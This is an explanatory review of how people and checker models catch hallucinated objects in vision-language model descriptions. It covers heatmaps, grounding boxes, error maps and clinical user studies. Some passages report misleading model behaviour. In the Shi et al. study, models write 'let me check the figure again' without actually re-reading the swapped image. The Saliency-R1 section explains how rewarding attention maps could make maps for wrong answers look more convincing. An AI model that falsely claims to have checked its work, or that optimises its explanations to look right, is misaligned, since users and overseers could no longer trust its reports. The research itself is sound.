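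The abstract of *AnswerMap* also reports that the map can repair half of the model's wrong answers. For 500 questions about text in photographs, the researchers cut out the map's brightest region at full resolution and gave the model this close-up alongside the original image. The close-up corrected 50% of the 42 questions the model had got wrong. A close-up of a random region corrected 38%, so much of the effect had little to do with the map. The map's close-up also spoiled 4% of the 458 answers that had been right. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four questions. With random close-ups, it fell to 89.0%.

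### Removing what provoked the error

Chen and colleagues used their search method, EAGLE, to find what caused wrong answers about whether an object was present. If a model wrongly answered "yes", they searched for the image regions that lowered the probability of "no" and removed them one by one until the answer changed. When at most 10% of the regions could be removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best competing method on each of the three models tested.

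The regions it found are often plausible causes of the invented words. InternVL3.5 reported televisions where there were only reflections. Qwen2.5-VL mistook a reflective surface for a phone screen, and in another photograph reported a bicycle because of circular patterns. For a developer, knowing the region is more useful than a risk score because it suggests what kind of training image the model needs.

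EAGLE does not find the errors itself, though. Its search requires the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues state that they assume someone has already identified the hallucination. If someone ran the same search on a correct "yes", hiding the right part of the real object would often turn it into "no", as the 41% in the table above suggests. A change in the answer after a region is removed is therefore no sign that the original answer was wrong.

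A corrected answer can also be partly a reaction to the editing. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL first answered that there was no truck in the photograph. After the removal, it answered that there was a truck, partly hidden by a large black shape that someone seemed to have edited into the picture. The shape was presumably the removed region.

### Influence is not truth

A heatmap shows a person where the influence on a word came from, but that influence can be just as strong for an invented word as for a correct one. A trained detector has an advantage because it has learned from thousands of object mentions, labelled as real or invented, how to weigh numbers that the map doesn't show. An intervention also has an advantage because it runs the model again and so produces new evidence.

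This limit would remain even if the heatmap were perfectly faithful. Both probabilities in the log-likelihood ratio, for example, come from the model, and neither is checked against what the photograph shows. Suppose a model describes a reflection in a window as a television. "Television" might have a probability of 0.70 with the photograph and 0.05 with the blurred copy, a ratio of about 2.6. If the photograph also shows a fork half under a napkin, the word "fork" might have a ratio of only 0.18 because the preceding words already made it likely. A rule that keeps only words with strong visual influence would delete "fork" and keep the incorrect "television".

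Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the same point about text. If a model answers a question from a passage that contains a wrong date, that date may be the word in the answer that depends most on the passage. Strengthening the passage's influence would then make the answer less accurate, even though it would follow the source more closely.

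Weak influence from the image is a reasonable warning sign for words that come from the language prior, which include many invented objects. Even a perfect measure of influence would not flag misread objects, because the model did use the picture. A map can still help with these if it leads someone to look at the window and see that the television is a reflection. The person catches the mistake by checking the photograph, and a second model that examined the same region could do something similar.

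## Can a model point to the evidence for what it says?

A model can also make its description checkable by marking the location of each object it names. For example, a grounded captioning model writes "a man eating with a fork" and gives locations for "man" and "fork". Each location can be a box, a point, or a mask that covers the object's exact pixels. If the box for "fork" contains only a hand and some bread, a reader can see that the word is wrong.

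### Boxes written as text

A VLM can produce a box the same way it produces words. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) built MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. They added 200 tokens to its vocabulary, 100 for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones. After a sentence about a finding, the model writes four of these tokens, for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. The X-ray is 518 pixels wide, so each horizontal position covers about five pixels.

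The model learns to write these tokens by predicting the next token in reports for which annotators have drawn boxes around the findings in the image. Such reports are scarce and made up only 14% of MAIRA-2's 510,848 training examples. Nearly all the rest were ordinary reports without boxes. Even in annotated reports, a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) gets no box because there is nothing to mark.

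*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) applies the same technique to everyday images, using 1,025 coordinate tokens. Its model explains what is wrong with a caption and draws a box around the relevant part of the image.

Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *CURE*, taught a medical VLM from Google, MedGemma-4B, to draw boxes using public X-ray datasets. They periodically tested the model on each dataset and then drew more training examples from those where it did badly. If $s_i$ is a weighted average of the box and text scores on dataset $i$, the chance of drawing the next example from that dataset is

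$$p_i = \frac{1 - s_i}{\sum_j (1 - s_j)}$$

With scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three datasets, the shares would be 27%, 33% and 40%.

### How often the boxes are right

Bannur and colleagues score the text and the boxes together. A language model judges whether the radiologist's own report supports each generated sentence. If it does and the sentence has a box, the box counts as correct when at least half of its area lies inside the boxes that annotators drew for the same finding. These are MAIRA-2's results on two sets of X-rays:

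| | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the radiologist's report supports | over 70% | 56% |
| Correct boxes, among supported sentences with a box | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Correct text and correct box, among all sentences with a box | 33.5% | 37.1% |

The last two rows also reveal how often the boxed sentences were right, ignoring their boxes. Let $B$ be the number of sentences with a box, $T$ the number of those with correct text, and $C$ the number with correct text and a correct box. For GR-Bench,

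$$\frac{T}{B} = \frac{C/B}{C/T} = \frac{0.335}{0.688} \approx 0.49$$

For PadChest-GR the result is 0.46. On both sets, the radiologist's report did not support about half of the boxed sentences, a larger share than among all sentences. This is probably because many of the sentences without boxes are ones like "No pneumothorax", which are true of most patients. Some unsupported findings may also be real ones that the radiologist left out. Still, a box doesn't mean that a sentence is more likely to be true.

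Newer systems have improved the text more clearly than the boxes. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) still treated MAIRA-2 as the state of the art in grounded reports. On PadChest-GR, CURE's boxes had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.265 with the annotators' boxes, compared with 0.256 for MAIRA-2. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) presents MAIRA-X, which wrote better reports than MAIRA-2 on the public MIMIC-CXR test set. *GRCD* (2026) describes changes between two X-rays and draws boxes around them, and scored 0.567 on a measure of whether the text mentions the right findings. RadGrounder, from *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), reached an overlap score of 43.6% on its own test set. These results come from different data and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

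### What a box proves

MAIRA-2 outputs the box after the sentence, so the coordinates can't have influenced the words. A captioner that used the same order would write "a man eating with a fork" before choosing any coordinates. It may have located a fork before writing the word, or its language prior may have supplied "fork" and the model then had to put the box somewhere. The boxes can also come from another model. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* proposes adding them to reports from an existing generator, and a reader couldn't tell from such a box what the generator had based its words on.

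A box also can't reveal influences from outside the image. MAIRA-2 can receive the patient's previous report as input, so it might copy an old finding and then box a plausible part of the new X-ray.

But a box is easier to check than a heatmap. A box labelled "fork" marks where the fork is supposed to be, so anyone who can see the photograph can check it. A heatmap for "fork" can highlight the man's hand and still be faithful.

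This check works for invented objects, but not for every kind of error. In an example from Messina and colleagues, MAIRA-2 boxed roughly the right area for the left collarbone but reported a fracture that wasn't there. The box contains a collarbone, so a reader without medical training would see nothing wrong. Sentences without boxes, such as "No pneumothorax," can also be false, and that mistake may be the most dangerous error in a report.

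A missing box is not reliable evidence that the model invented a finding, either. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether MAIRA-2 could locate findings it was given, and the model drew no box for 129 of 443 pairs of images and phrases.

Asking for boxes may also change the text. Messina and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 on the MIMIC-CXR test set with and without asking for boxes. With boxes, the share of reported findings that were correct rose from 57.8% to 63.9%, but the share of actual findings that the model reported fell from 53.3% to 39.7%. The model may have become more cautious, or it may have imitated the style of the grounded reports it was trained on, which came from other hospitals.

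Training can also lead a model to link a region too closely to disease. Datasets for locating phrases in images mostly contain abnormal findings, so a model may learn that a boxed collarbone usually has something wrong with it. Messina and colleagues trained CURE on descriptions of normal regions as well, then asked CURE and MAIRA-2 to locate and describe six parts of the chest, with 300 examples of each part. A language model compared the descriptions with the radiologists' reports and found invented abnormalities in 8.8% of CURE's descriptions and 26.5% of MAIRA-2's.

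That improvement came entirely from the two collarbones, where MAIRA-2's rate was about 60% and CURE's was 1%. CURE did worse on average over the other four regions, at 12.7% compared with 9.3% for MAIRA-2, and much worse on the outline of the heart, at 25.7% compared with 2.0%. MAIRA-2 was responding to a prompt meant for locating phrases, so these rates may not apply to its full reports.

### Claiming to look again

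Models that reason in writing often produce sentences such as "let me check the figure again". *AnswerMap* notes that a reader can't check such a sentence against the image because it doesn't name a region. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such statements by swapping the image.

The researchers made 800 pairs of similar images, mostly mathematical figures, diagrams and charts. The images in each pair differ in a detail that changes the answer to the same question. The model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then replaced it with the other, kept the reasoning, added a sentence about checking the image again, and let the model continue. If the model looked again, it should give the answer for the new image.

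Here are the results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in a standard version and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. In the last column, the request to look again came from the user in a new message:

| Model | Accuracy without a swap | After the model's own "check" | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B, thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
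| 235B, standard | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B, thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The thinking models did worst, and accuracy fell further when the researchers kept more of the old reasoning. *AnswerMap* says the study shows that models rarely notice the swap, which fits the thinking models better than the standard ones. The larger standard model still answered 61.3% of the questions correctly for the new image.

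The models could use the new image, since the user's request restored most of the accuracy with the same reasoning still in place. They may still have had good reason to trust what they had already written, because models don't normally encounter an image that changes halfway through an answer. The added sentence wasn't the main problem, because accuracy was about the same or lower when Shi and colleagues swapped the image after the model had written such a sentence itself.

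Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. At one layer of the 235B thinking model, this attention rose by 1.07 on their scale after the model's own statement and by 2.21 after the user's request. But the second increase started from a lower level, and the final values were fairly close, at 2.41 and 2.85. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on the 8B thinking model, in which doubling the attention weights on the image raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, about halfway back to normal.

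The study covered 15 open models and didn't test free-form descriptions, but it gives users a reason to ask for a second look in a new message instead of relying on a model's claim to have checked.

### Rewarding a model for its heatmap

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tried to make a model's reasoning depend on the right part of the image by including a heatmap in its training. Their map has to be quick to compute, so it counts only what each patch contributes directly to a word's logit through attention. For patch $p$ and word $w$, the contribution is

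$$c_p = \sum_{\ell, h} \alpha_p^{(\ell,h)} \big\langle v_p^{(\ell,h)}, u_w \big\rangle$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight on the patch in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $v_p$ is what the head would add to the model's state if it read only that patch, and $u_w$ holds the output weights of the word. The method sets negative contributions to zero. To trace an answer back through the written reasoning, it multiplies the attention from the answer to the reasoning by the attention from the reasoning to the image.

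The training data were 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed to answer it. The saliency reward is the share of the map that falls inside this box:

$$r_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{box}} c_p}{\sum_{p} c_p}$$

The model also receives one point for a correct answer and one for using the required format. For each question, it generates eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

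For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The brightest point fell inside the box 38.6% of the time, up from 24.5%. Training without the saliency reward produced more than half of each gain. Adding that reward improved average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points.

Gong and colleagues also asked 12 volunteers to rate the maps for 10 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 for the trained one. The volunteers judged whether a map was coherent and fitted the question, the reasoning and the answer, but they didn't have to find errors. This tests plausibility on a very small set of examples, and the training had directly rewarded maps that cover the relevant region.

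Training a model to produce good maps can make the maps less informative. If all eight responses to a question are wrong but correctly formatted, their rewards differ only in the saliency term, so training favours the wrong answer with the best-looking map. A correct answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one in the same format, but the maps for wrong answers can still become more convincing. A reader who used a misplaced map as a warning would then miss more errors.

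The map also leaves out indirect influence and the feed-forward blocks, so a model could learn to direct attention to the box while still getting its answer through those routes. However, random noise inside the boxes lowered the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's, which is some evidence that the training changed what the model uses.

That test doesn't show whether individual maps are still faithful. Gong and colleagues' method did better than six others in deletion tests on captions, but those tests used a model that hadn't had this training. Repeating them on the trained model, separately for right and wrong answers, would show whether its maps had become less informative. The training also does little to help when a model describes a fork that isn't in the image, because every training example has a region that contains the evidence.

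### A second model that marks the error

A checker can instead compare the finished description with the image. Saito and colleagues tested such checkers on the roughly 104,300 labelled sentences in HalDec-Bench. They left out sentences that nobody could settle from the image, such as claims about a smell. Each model under test received an image and one sentence and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how well they matched. These are AUCs for separating correct sentences from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance:

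| Checker | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.604 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 0.811 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o | 0.758 | 0.582 | 0.559 | 0.589 |

The checkers did well on captions from older, weaker models and much worse on those from the strongest ones. They also scored their own mistakes leniently, with GPT-4o giving its own incorrect sentences higher scores than it gave Llama-4's. Most checkers favoured the first sentences in a caption, even though they saw each sentence separately, perhaps because opening sentences tend to be generic. They were worst at detecting wrong counts and directions.

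Averaging the scores of two checkers usually helped. Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini together reached 0.860 on ShareGPT's captions, but only 0.579 on Gemini 3 Pro's. All these checkers date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better, but they will also have to check captions from newer models.

Finding the exact error in a sentence is harder than judging whether the sentence contains one. Even when told that the sentence contained a mistake, the best of the four models tested, Llama-4 (400B), scored only 24.2% at identifying which words were wrong.

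GAVEL asks for the mistake's location in the image instead. Given an image and a sentence, the model has to explain any mismatch and box the relevant region. Gao and colleagues took their 5,606 test sentences from HalDec-Bench and had annotators write explanations and draw boxes. They also collected 35,249 sentences for training. The middle columns give the percentage of boxes whose IoU with the annotators' boxes reached each threshold, and the last gives GPT-5's rating of the explanations out of 100:

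| Model | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 54 |
| Gao and colleagues' trained model | 42.6 | 30.2 | 18.4 | 58 |

Explaining an error and locating it are evidently somewhat separate skills. GPT-5 explained errors better than Qwen3-VL-30B but located them less precisely, though its lead in the last column may be partly due to rating its own explanations. The model that Gao and colleagues trained started with the same scores as Qwen3-VL-8B. Training nearly tripled its location score at the loosest threshold but raised its explanation score by only four points.

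The box scores may also be low because an error can have more than one reasonable box. If a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image, one annotator might box the hand and another the whole place setting. Both boxes would lead a reader to the problem, but their IoU could be low.

A checker can also report errors that don't exist. On sentences without a mistake, GPT-5's explanations scored 58, its lowest score in any category. InternVL3.5-8B scored 82 on those sentences but no more than 54 on any type of error, which suggests that it often missed mistakes.

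For the description "a man eating with a fork", a good checker would draw a box around the man's hand and explain that it holds bread, which would let a reader correct the sentence. But the checker compares the sentence with the photograph without examining how the first model produced it, so a developer still wouldn't know whether that model misread the bread or wrote "fork" because of the preceding words.

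## Do heatmaps help people who can see the image catch mistakes?

Heatmaps help people check a description if they lead people to reject more words for things that aren't in the image, without also rejecting more correct words. To measure this, researchers need descriptions with known errors and a comparison group that judges them without heatmaps. They also need to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect words, because a single average can hide a drop in accuracy on one of them.

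Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $a$ the share of correct outputs that people accept, and $c$ the share of wrong outputs that they catch. Their overall accuracy is

$$(1 - e)\,a + e\,c$$

In a study described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), doctors received an AI system's diagnosis with either a local explanation, which marked the important parts of the image, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. If a quarter of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, overall accuracy would be 75.5% with local explanations and 70.5% with global ones. Local explanations would look clearly better, even though doctors caught slightly fewer mistakes with them.

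Ratings of quality or trust, such as those that Cafagna and colleagues and *Saliency-R1* report, can't replace this measurement.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the AI changed a right decision to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. In a study of image descriptions, participants would judge whether the word "fork" matches the image before they see the heatmap and again afterwards.

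At a realistic error rate, such a study needs a large number of judgements. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups takes about $16\,p(1-p)/d^2$ judgements of wrong sentences in each, where $p$ is the share of errors people catch. If they catch about half, detecting a five-point improvement takes 1,600 such judgements per group, and more if each person judges many sentences. At GPT-5's rate of 6.5% wrong sentences, each group would have to judge about 24,600 sentences to see that many wrong ones. Researchers therefore use material with many more errors, but people who see a mistake every few minutes may stay more alert than people who rarely see one.

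Researchers can also plant the errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for mistakes in radiology reports without knowing how many had been inserted. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with none, they logged three errors in total. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A study of heatmaps should therefore also record which errors people catch, since catching one serious error may matter more than catching ten harmless ones.

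### The closest test to a free description

No published study seems to have tested whether heatmaps help people catch errors in free-form descriptions, but the data for one exists. HalDec-Bench has labels for more than 100,000 sentences, and *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) has about 6,900 outputs from twelve models, with hallucinations marked by 211 annotators.

The closest experiment used chest X-ray reports. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that inspects one part of the chest at a time, writes down what it finds there, and then composes the report. Reviewers identified more of the erroneous reports with this record of regions and reasoning than without it, but they took longer.

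This is encouraging, but the record combines marked regions with written reasoning, so the regions may not be what helped. The extra time may also have helped, because reviewers might find more errors when they spend longer on a report, whatever they are shown.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked them to guess which object in the photograph each map was for. This measures whether a map is specific to one object, but participants had no false statement to catch.

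The remaining evidence comes from people judging labels, short answers and single medical findings.

### Maps compared with other kinds of help

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 members of the public on image classification. Each person saw a photograph, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else. The others also had one of these:

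- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the label's score
- a map of the most prominent object in the photograph
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The map of the prominent object came from a separate program that ignored the classifier, so it works as a placebo.

One set of photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the other showed 120 breeds of dog. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had added faint noise that fools the classifier. These are the average accuracies:

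| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and people did significantly better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the placebo. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone.

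Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On ImageNet, people with a map were about 2 to 4 points more accurate than people with only the confidence score, who reached 84.8%. People were more willing to accept labels with every explanation except the placebo, and this may account for part of the gain, since accepting more labels raises accuracy when most are right. But the placebo group also gained, so at least some of the benefit did not come from showing what the classifier relied on.

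One example shows why similar photographs can be more useful than a heatmap. The classifier labelled a bee eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet. A heatmap on the bird shows only that the classifier used the bird. Three photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater doesn't have, which is new evidence about the label. Photographs help less when the right and wrong answers look nearly the same, as with two breeds of mountain dog or two breeds of setter. They would also add little for a fork, since most people already know what one looks like.

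Nguyen and colleagues also compared three overlap scores that researchers use to rank heatmaps, including the pointing game and IoU, with how often people judged the label correctly. For correctly labelled photographs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.22, so a map that covers the object well is not much more likely to lead people to the right decision.

Experts also did worse with heatmaps than with similar photographs. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. These groups are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as for the public on ImageNet.

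### The right region beside a wrong answer

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to explain why attention maps failed to help people in visual question answering. A model is shown a photograph of a dump truck and asked what kind of truck it is. It answers "pickup", and the wrong answer looks well supported because the map highlights the truck.

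Their participants saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether a model would answer correctly. They were more likely to predict success when the model's attention map resembled a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. This resemblance was a poor guide, because the model's maps matched the human maps about equally well whether its answer was right (an average rank correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31).

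Ray and colleagues therefore added a second heatmap, the error map. They trained a separate module to predict whether the model would fail on a question, then used Grad-CAM to find the parts of the photograph that raised the predicted chance of failure. If the error map and the attention map both highlight the truck, the reader has reason to doubt the answer even though the model used the right region.

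Four separate groups made the predictions, with between 2,250 and 3,960 ratings per group:

| Shown with the photograph and question | All | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Best single attention head and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Map trained to resemble human attention, and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

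The ordinary attention map changed accuracy by less than a point in every column, though it may have misled people on some questions. The paper's abstract gives the benefit of the new maps as "an expected 30%", while the table shows a rise of about three points.

The improvement on wrong answers is larger, at 11 points for the third group, but that group also became worse at recognising correct ones. If only 6.5% of outputs were wrong and the same rates held, overall accuracy would fall from 63.1% without a map to 59.6% for the third group, because participants would wrongly doubt more correct outputs. It would rise to 64.6% for the fourth group, which improved on both kinds of answer.

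People may also not have needed the error map. The module behind it correctly predicted the model's success about 70% of the time, while people who saw its maps were right 60% of the time. No group saw the module's prediction in words, such as "this answer is probably wrong", which might have helped them more than a heatmap.

Ray and colleagues describe a contrived map that illustrates a similar point. It has a bright spot in the centre when the module predicts that the answer is correct, and randomly scattered brightness otherwise. The map is unrelated to how the model reaches its answer, but it scored about three times as high as the best real map on their measure of how well a map could help people predict errors. A map can evidently be useful without being faithful, if its appearance reflects information from another source about whether the answer is correct.

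### Maps beside a fluent explanation

Fluent text, such as an image description, can persuade people on its own. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible written explanations led people to accept wrong predictions, an error called over-reliance.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and heatmaps directly. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays, but no specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

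In four conditions of 20 X-rays each, the suggestion came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. The system was right 70% of the time in every condition. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. They were also 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both, so adding a map to the text reduced over-reliance.

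Part of the map's effect was to make people less willing to agree with the system. Participants with only the text agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions, which helped them when it was right and harmed them when it was wrong. When the suggestion was correct but its explanation was poor, they were 5.7 points more accurate than participants with both the text and the map.

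Kayser and colleagues also found that explanations helped when good ones accompanied correct findings or poor ones accompanied wrong findings. In one case, the system wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. But an explanation can be mostly correct even when the finding is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow on the lung and attaches the wrong diagnosis to it.

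When the explanations matched, text and map together improved accuracy by 4.3 or 6.3 points over no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When they didn't match, the map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A clinician can't know in advance which case applies, because that would require knowing whether the finding is correct.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. On average, they ranked the written explanations first and the heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also believed the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both were designed to be equally accurate.

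Someone checking a description always has the text, so the relevant comparison is probably between text alone and text with a map. When the suggestion was wrong, people did better with the map. However, each suggestion in the experiment named only one finding, while a description may mention ten or twenty objects, each with its own map.

### Following wrong advice

People can rely heavily on wrong AI suggestions even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

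Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps reduce this effect, and their results are the most favourable to heatmaps of any here. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps.

The advice was a category on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's category up or down by one and counted how often the radiologists followed the wrong advice. The radiologists saw the advice before deciding in half of these readings and after deciding in the other half. When it came after, the researchers counted how often a radiologist changed a correct decision to match it.

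| | AI advice | AI advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct decision to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The figures in both rows were about half as high with the maps. On mammograms with unaltered advice, radiologists were 86.2% accurate unaided and 90.1% accurate with the advice and maps. The least experienced radiologists improved most. When wrong advice was shown first, they followed it in 20.0% of cases with the maps and 41.7% without them, but there were only two radiologists at each level of experience.

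After adjusting for other differences, a statistical model estimates that the odds of following wrong advice shown first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without them. The raw counts in the table give a larger effect, 0.38 times.

The order of the sessions could also explain part of the fall. If every radiologist did the three conditions in the same order, they saw the maps on their third reading of the same mammograms, after a session with advice that was often wrong. That session alone might have made them more sceptical, without any map. After a month, they would remember individual images less well but might still have the same general impression of the system.

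Planted errors may also make heatmaps seem more useful than they are. The researchers changed the category, but Grad-CAM computes its map from the model, so a map could still fit the model's original advice. A radiologist who saw a faint, scattered map beside a suspicious category would have reason to doubt the category. When a model makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same faulty calculation as the advice and may fit that advice perfectly, as with the truck. An invented "fork" in a description is a mistake of this kind. The study was also a simulation at one centre, and half of its mammograms showed cancer, a far higher share than in screening.

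### Where people stop looking

A heatmap draws the eye to part of the image, which helps when the error is visible there, like the bread in the man's hand. But people who look more at one place look less at others. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, where radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. The study included 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience, according to its abstract, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The shift can be useful because radiologists get to suspicious areas sooner.

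AI marks on a mammogram could be harmful if they miss a cancer, because the radiologist may then spend less time on the area that contains it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme to study how wrong AI suggestions affect where they look and how accurate they are. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the team concluded that limiting over-reliance depends on accurate marks and carefully chosen thresholds for showing them. A heatmap for an image description explains a word instead of marking a suspicious area, but it could also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

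A description can also leave things out. If the model doesn't mention a child at the edge of the photograph, there is no word for the child and so no heatmap to check. Someone could confirm every word and still not notice that the description omits the most important thing in the picture. They could look for areas that no word's heatmap highlights, but a model may use an area without mentioning what is in it.

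### Looking at the photograph again

People could instead look at the photograph again without a heatmap and check whether each object mentioned in the description is there. This takes no computation and works with every model. None of these experiments included a group that was told only to look again, for as long as the others spent with their heatmaps.

That comparison matters because explanations take time. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and text. If extra time alone makes people more accurate, explanations could help partly by slowing them down. A fair test would give one group the description and a reminder to find each named object, and another group the same description with maps. A third group could receive maps for the wrong words, to show whether any bright spot makes people look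 harder.

A heatmap also saves less work than it seems to when the object described is absent from the image. A reader can confirm "dog" by finding one dog, and a good map shows where to look. But if the description mentions a fork and the map highlights an empty hand, there could still be a fork elsewhere, so the reader has to search the rest of the photograph before rejecting the word.

For a man at a small table, that search takes a few seconds, less time than most people would need to open and interpret a heatmap. Heatmaps have a better chance of saving time in a crowded street scene or an X-ray, where a relevant detail is small and the reader doesn't know where to start. Even there, looking at the photograph or scan before reading the AI's output may be safer, because it gives the reader an independent impression to compare against. AuntMinnieEurope lists this as a possible safeguard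 for mammography, along with writing the first impression down.

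## How can blind and low-vision users check a description?

People who can't see a photograph can't use a heatmap either, and they can often judge a description only by whether it makes sense in context. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues interviewed six blind Twitter users as they read 14 tweets with automatic captions (*Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, 2017). Four of the captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that some would be.

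Participants still tended to explain the errors away. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people may say "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant suggested that an older man on the skateboard would fit the message. The participant had said she trusted captions only about half the time and usually checked with her daughter before sharing a picture, but she would probably have shared this one as a photograph of a skateboarder.

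MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to see whether the wording of a caption could make them more sceptical. Each person read ten tweets with captions that expressed the software's confidence in one of four ways. Some stressed that the caption was probably right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others that it might be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). The other two versions expressed these two framings in words instead of numbers.

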